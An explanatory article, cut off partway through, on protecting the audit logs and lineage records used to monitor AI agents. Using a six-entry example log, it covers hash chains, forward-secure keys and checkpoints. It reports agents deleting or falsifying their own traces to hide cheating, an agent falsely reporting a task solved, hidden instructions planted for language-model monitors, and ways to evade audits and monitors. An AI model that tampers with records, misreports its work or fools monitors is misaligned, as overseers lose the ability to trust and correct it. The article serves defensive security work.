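# Securing the stored audit and lineage records used to monitor AI agents

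## What agent monitors store and what securing it means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out over many steps, using tools to do things such as read files, query a database, send email or run code. A monitor is a person, an ordinary program or another language model that reads records of the agent's behaviour to find out whether it has done something harmful. These records are stored, often over many sessions. Anyone who can alter them can mislead the monitor, and copying them exposes the data the agent handled. Operating systems have long had ways to protect their logs, but agent logs are harder to protect, mainly because the software being monitored usually writes them.

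### How an agent runs and where records arise

The language model only produces text. Separate software, the harness, runs the agent, passes on its tool calls and usually writes its log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) describes the cycle for OpenClaw and similar assistants, which run in an environment the user controls. An event arrives, such as a message or a scheduled trigger. The harness gathers the session's history, relevant notes from memory and descriptions of the available tools, builds a prompt from them and calls the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to a list of messages and calls the model again with the longer list. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or it reaches a step limit. The session then ends, but the memory files remain, and later sessions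 can load them.

Each hand-over in this loop can leave a record. The harness handles every prompt, reply, tool call and result. The company that serves the model may keep its own copy of each call, and a mail server logs what it delivers. Pirch and colleagues recommend that agents log many events, from permission checks and credential access to memory updates and outgoing messages. In practice, they mostly found a simple text file that a malicious tool can overwrite. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to audit the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, and a model from another vendor to judge them again. Neither model found a framework that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

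### Six log entries

A small constructed log serves as an example in what follows. It is adapted from a test scenario in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026), in which an agent stores a confidential forecast in memory and, days later, includes it in a routine report. In this log, the agent also mails the report outside the firm.

| Entry | Session | What happened | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
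| e1 | 1, Monday | A user asks the document agent to collect figures for Thursday's operations report | – |
| e2 | 1, Monday | The agent reads a confidential revenue forecast | e1 |
| e3 | 1, Monday | It saves a note of the main figures to memory | e2 |
| e4 | 2, Thursday | It loads the note | e3 |
| e5 | 2, Thursday | It drafts the report | e4 |
| e6 | 2, Thursday | It emails the report to an address outside the firm | e5 |

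Neither session looks alarming alone. Monday ends with a note to memory, and Thursday starts with the agent fetching its own note. The last entry, written out in full, might look like this:

| Field | Content of e6 |
|---|---|
| Position | Entry 6, session 2 |
| Time | Thursday, 16:12:40 |
| Agent | Document agent, version 2.4 |
| Acting for | Account r.mora |
| Tool | Send email |
| Arguments | Recipient's address; fingerprint of the attached report |
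| Approval | "Confirm" clicked in the chat window, account r.mora, 16:12:31 |
| Result | Mail server accepted the message |
| Derived from | e5 |
| Payload | Fingerprint of the full message, which sits in separate storage |

The payload is the full content of an entry, as opposed to the small record that identifies it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) separates the two so that investigators can check the small records without opening the sensitive text. Its entries contain more than e6. Each records the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the information the agent drew on, the versions of the code, and the identity of any other agent that delegated the task.

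The fields a log records determine what anyone can find out later. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and looked for the one relevant policy check. A text search over plain logs returned 79 matches, while a query on the structured field returned the right one. They wrote both the scenario and the queries, so the size of the gap means little, but it is believable that structured fields make such searches more precise. A missing field does more damage than a badly organised one. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a current draft internet standard for agent identity lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would show that the agent asked to send an email, but not whether it was addressed to someone outside the firm.

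### Audit log, lineage graph, monitor state

The six entries, in order and with their fields, form an audit log, a stored record of an agent's actions, approvals and results for later checking.

The "derived from" column is the start of a lineage graph, which records the data, memory entries and actions that each item came from. In Cai and colleagues' version, each node is a tool call with its arguments and session number, and each edge has a confidence score and a label naming the original source. The edges lead back from e6 through the draft and the note to the forecast. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a separate edge for each argument of a call and treats any value of unknown origin as hostile.

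Lineage edges vary considerably in reliability. The harness can directly record that e4 loaded the note saved in e3, but it can only be inferred that the wording of the report in e5 came from the note rather than from something the model already knew. *LMLineage* (2026) makes this kind of inference by comparing words and meanings, and attributes part of the output to the model's internal knowledge. *Agent libOS* (2026) is more cautious and records only structural links between records, without making claims about causation. Protecting a graph of inferred edges against tampering preserves the original inferences, including any mistakes in them.

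Monitor state is what a monitor carries from one session to the next, such as labels, scores, baselines and summaries. Cai and colleagues' tool saves its labels and graph to disk when a session ends and reloads them when the next begins, so the note is still labelled "from the confidential forecast" on Thursday. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) keeps suspicion scores and excerpts of past activity, grouped by similarity. This state is partly a judgement about people and their work, which makes it more sensitive than a list of tool calls. The monitor also uses it to make its next decision, so an attacker who removes the label from the note can affect that decision without touching the log.

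### What would go wrong with the six entries

Integrity means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered recorded entries without detection. If it fails, an insider can change the recipient in e6 to a colleague's address, making the leak look like an internal memo. Deleting e2 would leave a note with no visible source. Moving e3 ahead of e2 would make the note look older than the reading it came from.

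Completeness, which is easy to confuse with integrity, means that every event that should have gone into the log did go in. If the harness never writes e6, then e1 to e5 are still genuine, unaltered and in order, but they show an agent that drafted a report and stopped. Zhao gives a short proof that no reliable rule that reads only the agent's log can certify that every email had approval, because the log is the same whether the agent sent an unapproved email and left it out or sent nothing. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a later paper on what records of decisions must preserve, builds on this result.

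Such omissions happen even without an attacker. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, rejects any reply in which the model makes several tool calls at once, then saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls the model had made. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, they counted 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. A reader cannot tell from a record whether it is one of the 33.

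An entry is authentic when it comes from the writer it names. The approval in e6 names the account r.mora. If any program with access to the log file could have added that line, the firm may discipline someone who never saw the email. Even when an entry is authentic, a confirmation in the agent's own interface shows that an event occurred under an account but does not show what the person understood, as Zhao notes.

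Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the records, and logging itself weakens it. The tool call in e2 returns the forecast, so a harness that logs full results makes a second copy of a confidential document, possibly in a less guarded place than the first. e3 and e5 add paraphrases. A thief could then get the forecast from the log without opening the planning folder.

Availability means that authorised readers can access the records when they need them. In Zhao's worked case, which is also invented, an hour of one server's log is lost during a storage migration. The auditor then has to call one email undecidable, because an approval missing from the surviving records may still have existed. If Monday's entries were lost from the example, nobody could establish the origin of the note that e4 loads.

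### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Cryptography has standard tools for integrity and authenticity. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as the 32 bytes produced by the common SHA-256. The "fingerprint" in e6 is one of these strings. The same input always gives the same output, changing one letter gives a completely different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Computing a hash requires no secret, so an intruder who rewrites e6 can also replace the hash stored next to it. The hash helps only if a good copy of it is stored where the intruder can't reach it.

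A message authentication code is computed with a secret key, so an intruder without the key can't produce a valid code for the edited e6. But whoever checks the code needs the same key and could have used it to forge the entry. The code is therefore adequate inside one firm but does little to convince an outsider that the firm didn't fabricate e6 later.

A digital signature uses two keys. The holder of the private key signs, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature but can't create one. A signed e6 can show a customer or a court that the key's holder vouched for exactly those bytes, but not that the bytes are true or who had the key. In *MemLineage* (2026), a design that signs each note an agent saves to memory, the program that runs the agent holds the signing keys, and the security argument depends on the program keeping them safe.

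Chaining entries by their hashes and storing a short summary of the log with an outside party extend this protection from single entries to the order and length of the whole log. None of these measures hides the entries' content, which requires encryption, or fills in entries that were never written.

### A trace for debugging and a record for a dispute

Most tools for recording agents exist to help engineers. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that products such as LangSmith and Langfuse assume that the logs are editable and that the same cooperative party produces and reads them. These assumptions are reasonable for an engineer who wants to know why the draft in e5 came out garbled, because she has no motive to falsify logs that she will read herself.

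Suppose the forecast reaches a competitor. The firm blames the agent's vendor, and the vendor replies that a user clicked "Confirm". Whoever keeps the log is now a party to the dispute. Dai and colleagues call a record hearsay if only its writer vouches for it, and evidentiary if someone who was not there can check it without trusting the writer.

Zhao would have the parties define a statement like "a person approves every external email" before anyone opens the log. It can't be checked until they fix the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to check it, who writes each of them, and the rule for deciding. The case of e6 depends on that rule. The click in the chat window doesn't count if the policy requires a permission issued by a separate authorisation server, but it might under a looser policy.

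A good debugging trace can also lack the facts a dispute needs. Wen, Wang and Xu (2026), in *OpenRath*, give the example of a long run that ends in a correct answer, but nobody can say which branch of the work produced it, which memory item the agent recalled, or what the harness discarded when it compressed the context. Monitoring and settling disputes can also require different content. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave the model's reasoning out of their records because it varies between providers, raises privacy concerns and may be off limits under the provider's contract. Cai and colleagues' tool takes that reasoning as an input. If a firm stores only what a dispute requires, its monitor may lack material it needs, but storing everything a monitor could use leaves the firm with much more data to protect.

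### Where the disagreements lie

Researchers disagree about how much cryptography can do to secure these records. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a tamper-evident log as the basis for settling disputes between organisations, and explicitly list completeness as a non-goal. Zhao objects to the general idea that a signed log is enough, because some events never enter it. Both are right about the threat they address. The choice between them depends on whether someone rewriting e6 afterwards is more likely than the harness never recording it.

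If omission is the bigger worry, the choice of who writes the record matters. A second writer outside the harness's control, such as the firm's mail gateway, would expose a missing e6. But it would have no record of e2 to e5, which never pass through it, and every additional writer stores another set of sensitive data.

Who should be able to read the records is also contested. An investigator can't judge the leak without seeing the report, but if an unauthorized person gets the same access, the report has leaked again. Pirch and colleagues want selective logging and controlled access to the logs, which leaves open who decides what to log.

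*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) criticizes agent security because it "resets to zero every session". A monitor that kept no record of Monday's session would pass Thursday's email as ordinary. But if a monitor keeps labels between sessions, it also keeps any errors in them, so a wrong label on the note would carry over to every report that draws on it.

The last disagreement is about how long to keep logs beyond the legal minimum. A firm that deletes its logs after 48 hours loses e2 and e3 before the agent sends e6, while a firm that keeps them for five years also keeps a copy of the forecast for that long.

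## Why stored monitoring records become targets

The firm in the example keeps its log, so Monday's entries still matter on Thursday, when a monitor looks back at e2 to judge e6. Someone who wants the email to pass can change the record of the forecast days earlier, when nobody has a reason to look at it, without touching the email. If the firm wiped its log every evening, nobody would gain much by tampering with Monday's entries later in the week.

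### What changes when records persist

Monitors need old records because a single session can leave too much out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind's argument that its models are unable to scheme, or pursue hidden goals of their own. One of its objections is that single-session tests miss the awareness a model can build up over several sessions or in persistent memory. Similarly, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when several agents share a job, their planning and discussion are spread across many contexts, so no single log contains the full chain of reasoning. Seeing all of it requires pooling the logs, and an attacker who alters the pooled logs changes the evidence that every later check relies on.

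An attacker can also mislead a monitor that learns what is normal from stored activity by changing that activity gradually. Suppose the monitor flags any day when the document agent sends out more than twice its average daily volume over the previous 30 days, and the agent normally sends 10 megabytes a day. The monitor would flag a sudden jump to 43 megabytes. An attacker who raises the volume by 5% a day reaches 43 megabytes after 30 days without setting off an alert, because the average rises too and each day's total stays under twice the average. After the attacker leaves, the inflated average takes weeks to come down. The stored records are all genuine, so a check for tampering finds nothing.

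Stored records can also preserve errors that nobody planted. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Taglicht and colleagues gave agents persistent memory and email accounts and had researchers try to manipulate them. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes one agent that had no tool for deleting the message, so it reset its local mail program and reported the problem solved. The email stayed on the server. If an audit log stored that report, the record would be authentic and unaltered but wrong, and a monitor that relied on it months later would repeat the mistake.

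The store also brings together data that used to sit in separate places. The six entries contain one forecast, but a year of the same agent's logs might contain salary questions, contract drafts and customer complaints, which a thief would otherwise have to collect from several systems. Another agent in the same study refused to give a stranger a social security number, then forwarded the entire email that contained it. Permission to read whole log entries carries a similar risk, because a reader who needs one fact gets everything else in the entry too. Better evidence makes the store an even more attractive target. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing agents, acknowledges that higher grades of evidence mean more records, kept in more durable form.

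### Who might attack, and what would fail

| Attacker | Possible gain | What could happen to the six entries | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Confidential data from many sessions; cover for the break-in | Copies the forecast from e2; deletes entries that show the intrusion | Confidentiality; integrity and availability if the intruder can write to the store |
| Insider with access to the log | Escapes blame or shifts it to a colleague | Changes the recipient in e6, or adds an approval under r.mora's name | Integrity, authenticity |
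| Operator in a dispute | Avoids liability | Never records e6, withholds it, or gives two readers different versions | Completeness, availability, integrity |
| Malicious tool | Steers the agent or the monitor; hides its own behaviour | Returns a false result, which the harness records faithfully; overwrites the log if it can reach it | Integrity if it overwrites; with a false result alone, none of the five properties |
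| Monitored agent | A higher score or a finished task, without a reviewer seeing how | Keeps e6 out of the log, replaces it with a harmless action, or edits it afterwards | Completeness; integrity if it edits stored entries |

Companies have defended logs against intruders and insiders for decades. An operator is harder to guard against because it owns the machines, often holds the signing keys and decides what to hand over. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for collecting evidence from multi-agent systems, objects that "the record is produced by the suspects". It adds that no party has the whole record when the agents belong to different organisations, and that companies routinely withhold evidence from proprietary systems, even from the people it is used against.

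Zhao's proof about missing approvals assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its records but never records one it did not take. The proof still holds without this generous assumption, since a party that also invents entries only makes the auditor's job harder. But the auditor then has to question whether the recorded entries are real as well as whether any are missing.

A malicious tool is unusual because the agent has permission to use it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes tools as both targets of authorisation and sources of untrusted content. Its example is an inbox, which the agent is allowed to read and where strangers can leave instructions. A false result can do damage even if it contains no instructions. If the mail server falsely reported that it had rejected the message in e6, the harness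 would write "not sent", and every later check of the entry's signature would pass because nobody had changed the entry since it was written.

The monitored agent may itself tamper with its stored records. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ten combinations of model and harness, in which agents with broad access to the user's computer could delete or rewrite their own records. In some cases they did so because somebody asked or tricked them, and in others because it raised their score.

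Intent is harder to establish outside the laboratory. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government websites* reports that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, found that OpenAI agents deleted access records or made them inaccessible while collecting data from 55 institutional websites. The firm could not tell whether the agents were covering their tracks or responding to the constraints of a test. OpenAI replied that most of the activity involved routine research tasks. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an essay for the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks that current systems are still relatively bad at concealment, since recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning traces and logs. However, this assessment is based on incidents that people found, so it offers little reassurance about any that left no evidence.

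### Text aimed at the monitor

A person reading a log can tell evidence from instructions, but a language model serving as a monitor receives both in the same prompt and may act on a sentence it should only have examined. Suppose the forecast in e2 contains a line claiming that the planning office has cleared the document for outside readers. The harness copies that line into the payload along with the figures. On Thursday the monitor reads the line, treats the claim as true and lets e6 pass.

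Nobody has altered the log in this case, so signing the entries would guarantee only that the false line reaches the monitor intact. Because the firm stores the entry, the line can also mislead every monitor that reads it later. If one of them summarises Monday's session as "forecast, cleared for release", the claim remains in the summary even after someone deletes the payload.

Rein advises treating an agent's transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted input, and treating the systems that record and display them as security-critical. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) describes a more specific safeguard for an auditor that must detect prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads) that an attacker has spread over a long task. Language models propose an account of what happened and cite records to support it. Ordinary code then checks the citations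 and applies a fixed rule to reach the verdict, so a model's unsupported claim cannot by itself block an action. The safeguard seems weaker when hostile text misleads the models into reporting nothing, because they then cite no records for the code to check.

In the same study, the researchers excluded 17 of 1,809 cases (less than 1%) because the saved record did not contain enough about the state of the files afterwards to verify the effect under examination. They had set this exclusion rule before scoring the auditor, but an investigator of a real incident can't exclude the action that caused it just because its record is incomplete.

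### The July 2026 incident as a problem of evidence

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents should have been isolated from one another but had found a way to share a message board. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The report is also unusually open about the state of the records.

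The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader, overlapping set of 1,196, found by searching for references to the board. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no timestamps for single actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times of actions themselves and tested their method on 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved. If the six-entry log lacked timestamps in the same way, a reader could not tell whether the click on "Confirm" came before or after the email.

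To estimate how much data they were missing, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant board activity. But most of the transcripts were missing small parts, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset, and some ended early, so METR put its actual coverage at a bit over 90%. If that figure comes from the same 100 messages, its margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

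This check compares two records, so it misses anything absent from both. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster that ran the board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw none succeed. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the copy in any important way but could not rule it out. Some communication also took place off the board, though METR believes only a small minority did.

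METR relied on OpenAI's attestation that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and on having noticed no sign of redaction. This is weaker evidence than being able to check, though there is no evidence that the attestation was false. METR was not paid for the work, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction.

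METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool-call entries that agents had deliberately falsified, all of them in small tests. The investigators looked for subtler or larger cases and found none. They admit that sufficiently good tampering might leave no trace in a transcript, but argue that agents capable of it would probably have left some half-successful attempts along the way. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on those attempts having survived in the records too. Even the falsified entries in small tests show that Zhao's assumption, that an audited party never records an action it did not take, can fail in practice.

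Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

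As far as METR could tell, nobody had written those transcripts to mislead a reviewer, but they swayed the reviewer anyway. METR did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have caught a lie. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* argues that when two agents built on the same model confirm each other, they amount to "one opinion, not two". The criticism applies only partly to the investigators' work, because they checked some findings by hand, but they did not have time to read everything themselves.

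### OpenAI's statement about its logs

In its own technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, but states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This appears to contradict METR's 7% figure.

METR and OpenAI may have been describing different records. METR described the transcripts that OpenAI gave it, while OpenAI described the logs that reach its monitors and its graders, the programs that score agents' work. OpenAI's statement does not identify these logs as the transcripts METR received. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the scope of the investigation.

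If the two sets of logs are separate, both accounts can be true. In that case, the falsified entries appeared in the transcripts but not in the other copy, which would have been better evidence for outsiders to examine. If they are the same logs, OpenAI either missed the falsified entries or meant something narrower by "affected", such as that no false entry changed a score. The published wording doesn't show which explanation is correct. OpenAI could clarify this by saying where each set came from and letting METR compare a sample of transcripts with the monitors' copies.

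Even a clean log covers only the activity that reaches it. METR later ran a pilot exercise on OpenAI's internal monitoring, which CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reported in October. METR estimated that the system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong. It also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of recent actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. These figures come from a different exercise and can't be applied to July, but they are a reason to ask how much of agents' activity any statement about "the logs" covers.

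The evidence about who had attacked Hugging Face was firmer because two companies held separate records. OpenAI found stolen credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its response to the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

### Why more auditing can increase concealment

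According to METR, many agents in the incident had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They found a way to produce passing answers by cheating, but believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never built that check, so the expectation of an audit was enough to make the agents look for ways to hide their cheating.

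Joshua Gans and Richard Holden analyse this kind of incentive in an October 2026 working paper, *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment on real agents. According to Market Business News, a provider in the model sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent can follow an authorised path or take an unauthorised one, and if it takes the unauthorised path, it can spend effort hiding what it did. Some types of agent gain more from a violation than others.

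This simplified example uses invented numbers. Suppose an audit always finds a violation the agent doesn't hide, and the penalty is 100 points. Hiding the violation takes 6 points from the agent's payoff and cuts the chance that an audit finds evidence to one in ten. An agent that follows the rules earns zero. An agent that breaks them has an expected payoff equal to its gain from the violation, minus any points lost to hiding it, minus the expected penalty (the audit rate times the chance of finding evidence times 100).

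| Audit rate | Gain from violating | Payoff if open | Payoff if hidden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 3 | −1.2 | Violate openly |
| 2% | 10 | 8 | 3.8 | Violate openly |
| 20% | 5 | −15 | −3 | Obey the rules |
| 20% | 10 | −10 | 2 | Violate and hide |

Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% stops the agent with less to gain but leads the other to hide its violations. More auditing raises the expected penalty for an open violation, which makes hiding worthwhile for any agent that still intends to break the rules. The provider now audits ten times as often, but when it audits a violation by the agent that gains 10, it finds evidence only 10% of the time, down from 100%. It therefore still catches 2% of that agent's violations. A provider that looked only at the fall from 100% to 10% might think its problem had shrunk, an inference Gans and Holden warn against.

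Rare random audits can still deter every type of agent in their model if some evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot learn before acting whether it has been selected for an audit, and the provider can make the penalty large enough. In the simplified version, an audit rate of 2% is enough if the penalty rises to 2,500. The hidden violation then has an expected penalty of 5 points on top of the 6 for hiding, for a total of 11, which exceeds the gain of 10.

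All of this depends on the one-in-ten chance that evidence survives. If the agent could erase all the evidence for the same 6 points, it would gain a net 4 points whatever the penalty or audit rate, even if every run were audited. Deterring it would then require raising the number of points erasure takes, reducing the gain from the violation or rewarding the agent for stopping. For example, a 5-point credit for reporting that a task is impossible would exceed the 4 points left after a perfectly hidden violation.

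Gans and Holden consider such a case, in which a task is unsolvable but the agent gets credit only for completing it. The July incident fits their analysis quite well. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. This doesn't confirm Gans and Holden's analysis, because there was no comparison group of agents that expected no check or could earn credit for giving up.

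The condition that agents can't predict audits is also harder to meet than it sounds. *Blindfold* (2026) examines systems that certify an agent's behaviour by auditing randomly chosen runs. It finds that on the software it measured, the agent could learn the random choice without extra effort. An agent that knew what to look for could make the certificate invalid. Making a new random choice for each tool call, rather than one for the whole run, made the certificate valid again.

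The model's weakest assumption is probably that the agent cares about the penalty and the provider can set it. A developer can lower an agent's score in training, but this does not guarantee that the trained agent will weigh a possible future audit as the equations require. The point about erasure requires much weaker assumptions. If an agent can remove all evidence of e6, an auditor who picks that session will find nothing, whatever the agent's motives were.

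## The case for cryptographic proof: hash chains, checkpoints and outside anchors

Supporters of cryptographic proof want the removal of any entry, such as e6, to be detectable. They would store the log so that any later change creates a mismatch with a short value that somebody else already holds. An outsider could then check the log's history without trusting whoever keeps it. The mathematics is decades old and few people dispute it. The harder questions are who should hold the short value and what an attacker can do before the holder receives it.

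### A chain over six entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent sessions, traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping. If H is the hash function and h1 is the hash of the first entry, e1, then h2 = H(text of e2, h1), h3 = H(text of e3, h2), and so on up to h6. The table uses invented four-character hashes.

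| Entry | Previous hash it contains | Its own hash | Previous hash after a rebuild | Own hash after a rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | – | 3f9a | – | 3f9a |
| e2 | 3f9a | 81c4 | 3f9a | 2ad8 |
| e3 | 81c4 | d207 | 2ad8 | 6e15 |
| e4 | d207 | 5be6 | 6e15 | c38f |
| e5 | 5be6 | a913 | c38f | 04d1 |
| e6 | a913 | 7c0e | 04d1 | 1b47 |

Suppose an insider wants to hide the source of the report's figures and rewrites e2 so that the agent appears to have read a published summary. The new text hashes to 2ad8, but e3 still contains the old hash, 81c4, so a verifier that recomputes the hash of e2 finds a mismatch at e3. A program that only compares stored hashes with each other would miss the edit if the insider left the old hash next to the new text.

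*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format built on this check. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The draft requires a verifier to compare the hashes at every entry and flag any mismatch as tampering.

A more careful insider would also update the rest of the chain. He writes 2ad8 into e3, which changes the hash of e3 to 6e15, then writes 6e15 into e4, and continues to the end of the file. Every link in the rebuilt chain matches, and no step requires a secret. Sharif acknowledges that false records would break the chain "unless the attacker can also modify all subsequent records", which anyone who can write to the whole file can do.

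The same problem affects some new tools that advertise keyless verification. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source log for agents whose chain a customer can check without a key, an account or the vendor's permission. This is convenient, but the vendor can also change a record and rebuild the chain without a key. The customer can detect this only if they have a hash from before the change.

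In the example, that would be the original hash of e6. The rebuilt chain ends in 1b47 instead of 7c0e, so anyone who received 7c0e on Thursday evening can show that the file has changed since. A checkpoint is a short cryptographic summary of the log so far, given to a party that the log's keeper does not control. The compromise window is the time since the last checkpoint, and someone can still rewrite entries from that window undetected. If the firm sends a checkpoint every hour on the hour, the insider can change the recipient in e6 between 16:12:40 and 17:00, and the 17:00 checkpoint would record the false version.

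The hash check in Sharif's format also can't detect the deletion of a whole session, because each session starts a new chain. In the example, e1 to e3 form one chain and e4 to e6 another, so someone could delete Monday's chain and Thursday's would still pass. The "derived from" field in e4 would then point to a missing note, which might make a reader suspicious. Sharif recommends storing a summary hash of each session in a separate append-only system, which would show that Monday's session had existed. A single chain across all sessions would also expose the deletion, as long as nobody rebuilt it.

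### Keys that change with every entry

A secret key prevents an outsider from rebuilding the chain, but an intruder who takes over the machine gets the key along with the log. The solution is to change the key after every entry and delete the old one. Before the log starts, a trusted person creates a key k1, keeps a copy somewhere safe and installs it on the machine. The machine then follows these rules:

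- the authentication code for e1 is MAC(k1, e1), the code for e2 is MAC(k2, e2), and so on;
- k2 = H(k1), k3 = H(k2), and so on;
- as soon as the machine has computed the next key, it deletes the current one.

Suppose an intruder takes over just after the machine has written e5. He finds k6, so he can forge e6 and everything after it. To change e2 without being detected, he would need k2, and getting k2 from k6 would require running the hash function backwards, which nobody knows how to do. An auditor with k1 can compute k2 and see that the altered e2 doesn't match its code.

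Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined the resulting property in 1997 and named it forward integrity. It means that an attacker who breaks in cannot forge entries written before the break-in. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a scheme that needs little computation and also encrypts the entries, so the attacker can't read the earlier ones either.

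The protection depends on the machine really deleting its old keys. Many firms run agents on virtual machines and take regular snapshots of them. An intruder who finds a snapshot from early Monday can use the k1 it contains to compute every later key and rewrite the whole log.

Anyone with the auditor's copy of k1 can also forge the entire log, which is the usual drawback of authentication codes. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) avoids this by using public-key cryptography to separate writing the log from checking it. Evolving keys protect an honest firm against someone who breaks in later, but even with this change they offer a customer little protection against a firm that was dishonest from the start. The firm had the first key before the log began and could have kept it.

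### Cutting off the end

If the intruder arrives after e6 and deletes e5 and e6 without changing anything else, the remaining four entries still form a valid chain, each with a valid code. They look exactly like a log copied just after the agent loaded its note on Thursday. Forward integrity doesn't prevent this deletion, because the intruder has forged nothing. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012), in *BAF and FI-BAF*, therefore require that an intruder be unable either to forge earlier entries in a secure log or to delete some of them selectively.

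One defence is to write an entry at regular intervals even when the agent is idle. After e6, the machine holds k7. If the intruder cuts the log back to e4, the next entry has to carry a code made with k5, which the machine no longer has. He can't fill the gap with routine idle entries, so the log stops at a suspicious time. A crash would also stop the log, so the auditor has to find out which happened.

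Another defence combines the codes of all entries into one running value and deletes the separate codes. If an intruder deletes the last two entries of a six-entry log, the running value no longer matches the log, and he can't work backwards from it to the value after four entries. He could still succeed if he found a copy of that earlier value in a backup.

Sharif's format ends a session with a closing record that contains a count of the entries. Because agents sometimes crash, the format also allows sessions without a closing record. A monitoring system then adds a substitute that gives crash recovery as the trigger. If an intruder deletes e5, e6 and the closing record, the remaining file looks like a crashed session, and the monitoring system would add a substitute closing record to it.

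The simplest remedy is to store the count elsewhere. If an outside party holds the checkpoint "six entries, last hash 7c0e", a log of four entries cannot match it. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that anyone who holds a later entry can also show that the end of a log is missing. Neither method can detect the loss of entries written since the last copy left the machine.

### Merkle trees and proofs about part of a log

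Checking e2 against the last hash of a chain requires the hash of every later entry. In a log of a million entries this comes to about 32 megabytes, even if each later entry is reduced to its 32-byte hash. A Merkle tree makes the proof much smaller by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of the results, until only one hash is left. If L1 to L6 are the hashes of the six entries, the tree is:

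- A = H(L1, L2), B = H(L3, L4), C = H(L5, L6)
- D = H(A, B)
- root = H(D, C)

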